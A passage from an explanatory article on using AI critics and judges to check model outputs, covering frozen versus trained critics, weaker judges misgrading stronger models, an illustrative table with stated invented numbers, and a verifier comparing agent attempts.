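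The researchers also froze the critic, which bears on the disagreement between Kenton's and Gould's groups over whether a critic needs training. In biographies by the smaller Qwen3 model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with a frozen critic (82.5%) than with a trained one (81.7%). But this was partly because the generator wrote less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. By the sixteenth round, about 81% of the frozen critic's flags were false alarms, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's.

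On code, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% with the trained critic. The effect on the final programs was small, as the HumanEval scores of 92.1% and 93.3% differ by two problems out of 164.

Training with a validator that gave random verdicts made the biographies slightly less accurate. RLAC therefore depends on an outside source of truth, as SPOC and PAG do, but the source only has to confirm a particular fault rather than provide the whole answer.

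### When a weaker critic does harm

A critic that is a different model from the proposer catches more errors only if it can recognise them, and a weak critic may also reject good work. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges that marked other models' answers against their own. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own were wrong. They also overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

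For judges like these, the false rejection rate has a minimum. If the proposer gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge gets 70 right, only the proposer is right on at least 20 questions. The judge rejects all of those answers, which make up at least 22% of the proposer's correct answers.

The damage depends on what the system does with a rejected answer. The next table, again with invented numbers, uses the earlier proposer that gets 80 of 100 answers right. It adds a weaker critic from another company. Revision corrects 30% of the rejected wrong answers and makes half of the rejected right ones wrong.

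| Critic | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Wrong among those accepted | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same model | 60% | 5% | 13.6% | 80.4% |
| different, equally strong | 30% | 5% | 7.3% | 82.2% |
| different, weaker | 40% | 20% | 11.1% | 75.6% |

The weaker critic works better than the proposer checking itself if the system discards rejected answers, though it rejects 16 right answers instead of 4. If the system revises rejected answers, the weaker critic lowers the score by 4.4 points, and the proposer would do better with its own verdicts or with no critic.

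A different critic lets through a smaller proportion of wrong answers among those it accepts than self-checking does if its g / (1 − f) is lower, where g is the false acceptance rate and f is the false rejection rate. Here the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 for the weaker critic and 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 for the same model. If the weaker critic rejected half of the right answers and g stayed the same, its ratio would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, and it would do worse than self-checking on this measure too.

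RLAC uses an outside check on each objection. If such a check dismissed every false rejection and confirmed every real error, revision with the weaker critic would correct 3.6 wrong answers, leave the right answers unchanged and bring accuracy to 83.6%.

A weaker critic can also do well if it doesn't have to solve the task again. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare records of other systems' attempts at computer tasks. When one attempt in a pair had succeeded and the other had failed, the model scored the successful one higher 77.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The program averaged 20 possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which produces fewer ties than keeping only the most probable score.

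One pair of attempts came from Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and stronger model, which had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the slow query to finish and compared its output with the faster query's. In the failed attempt, it built a new database instead of comparing the outputs on the real one. Gemini could spot the missing check by reading the record, without having to write a faster query itself.
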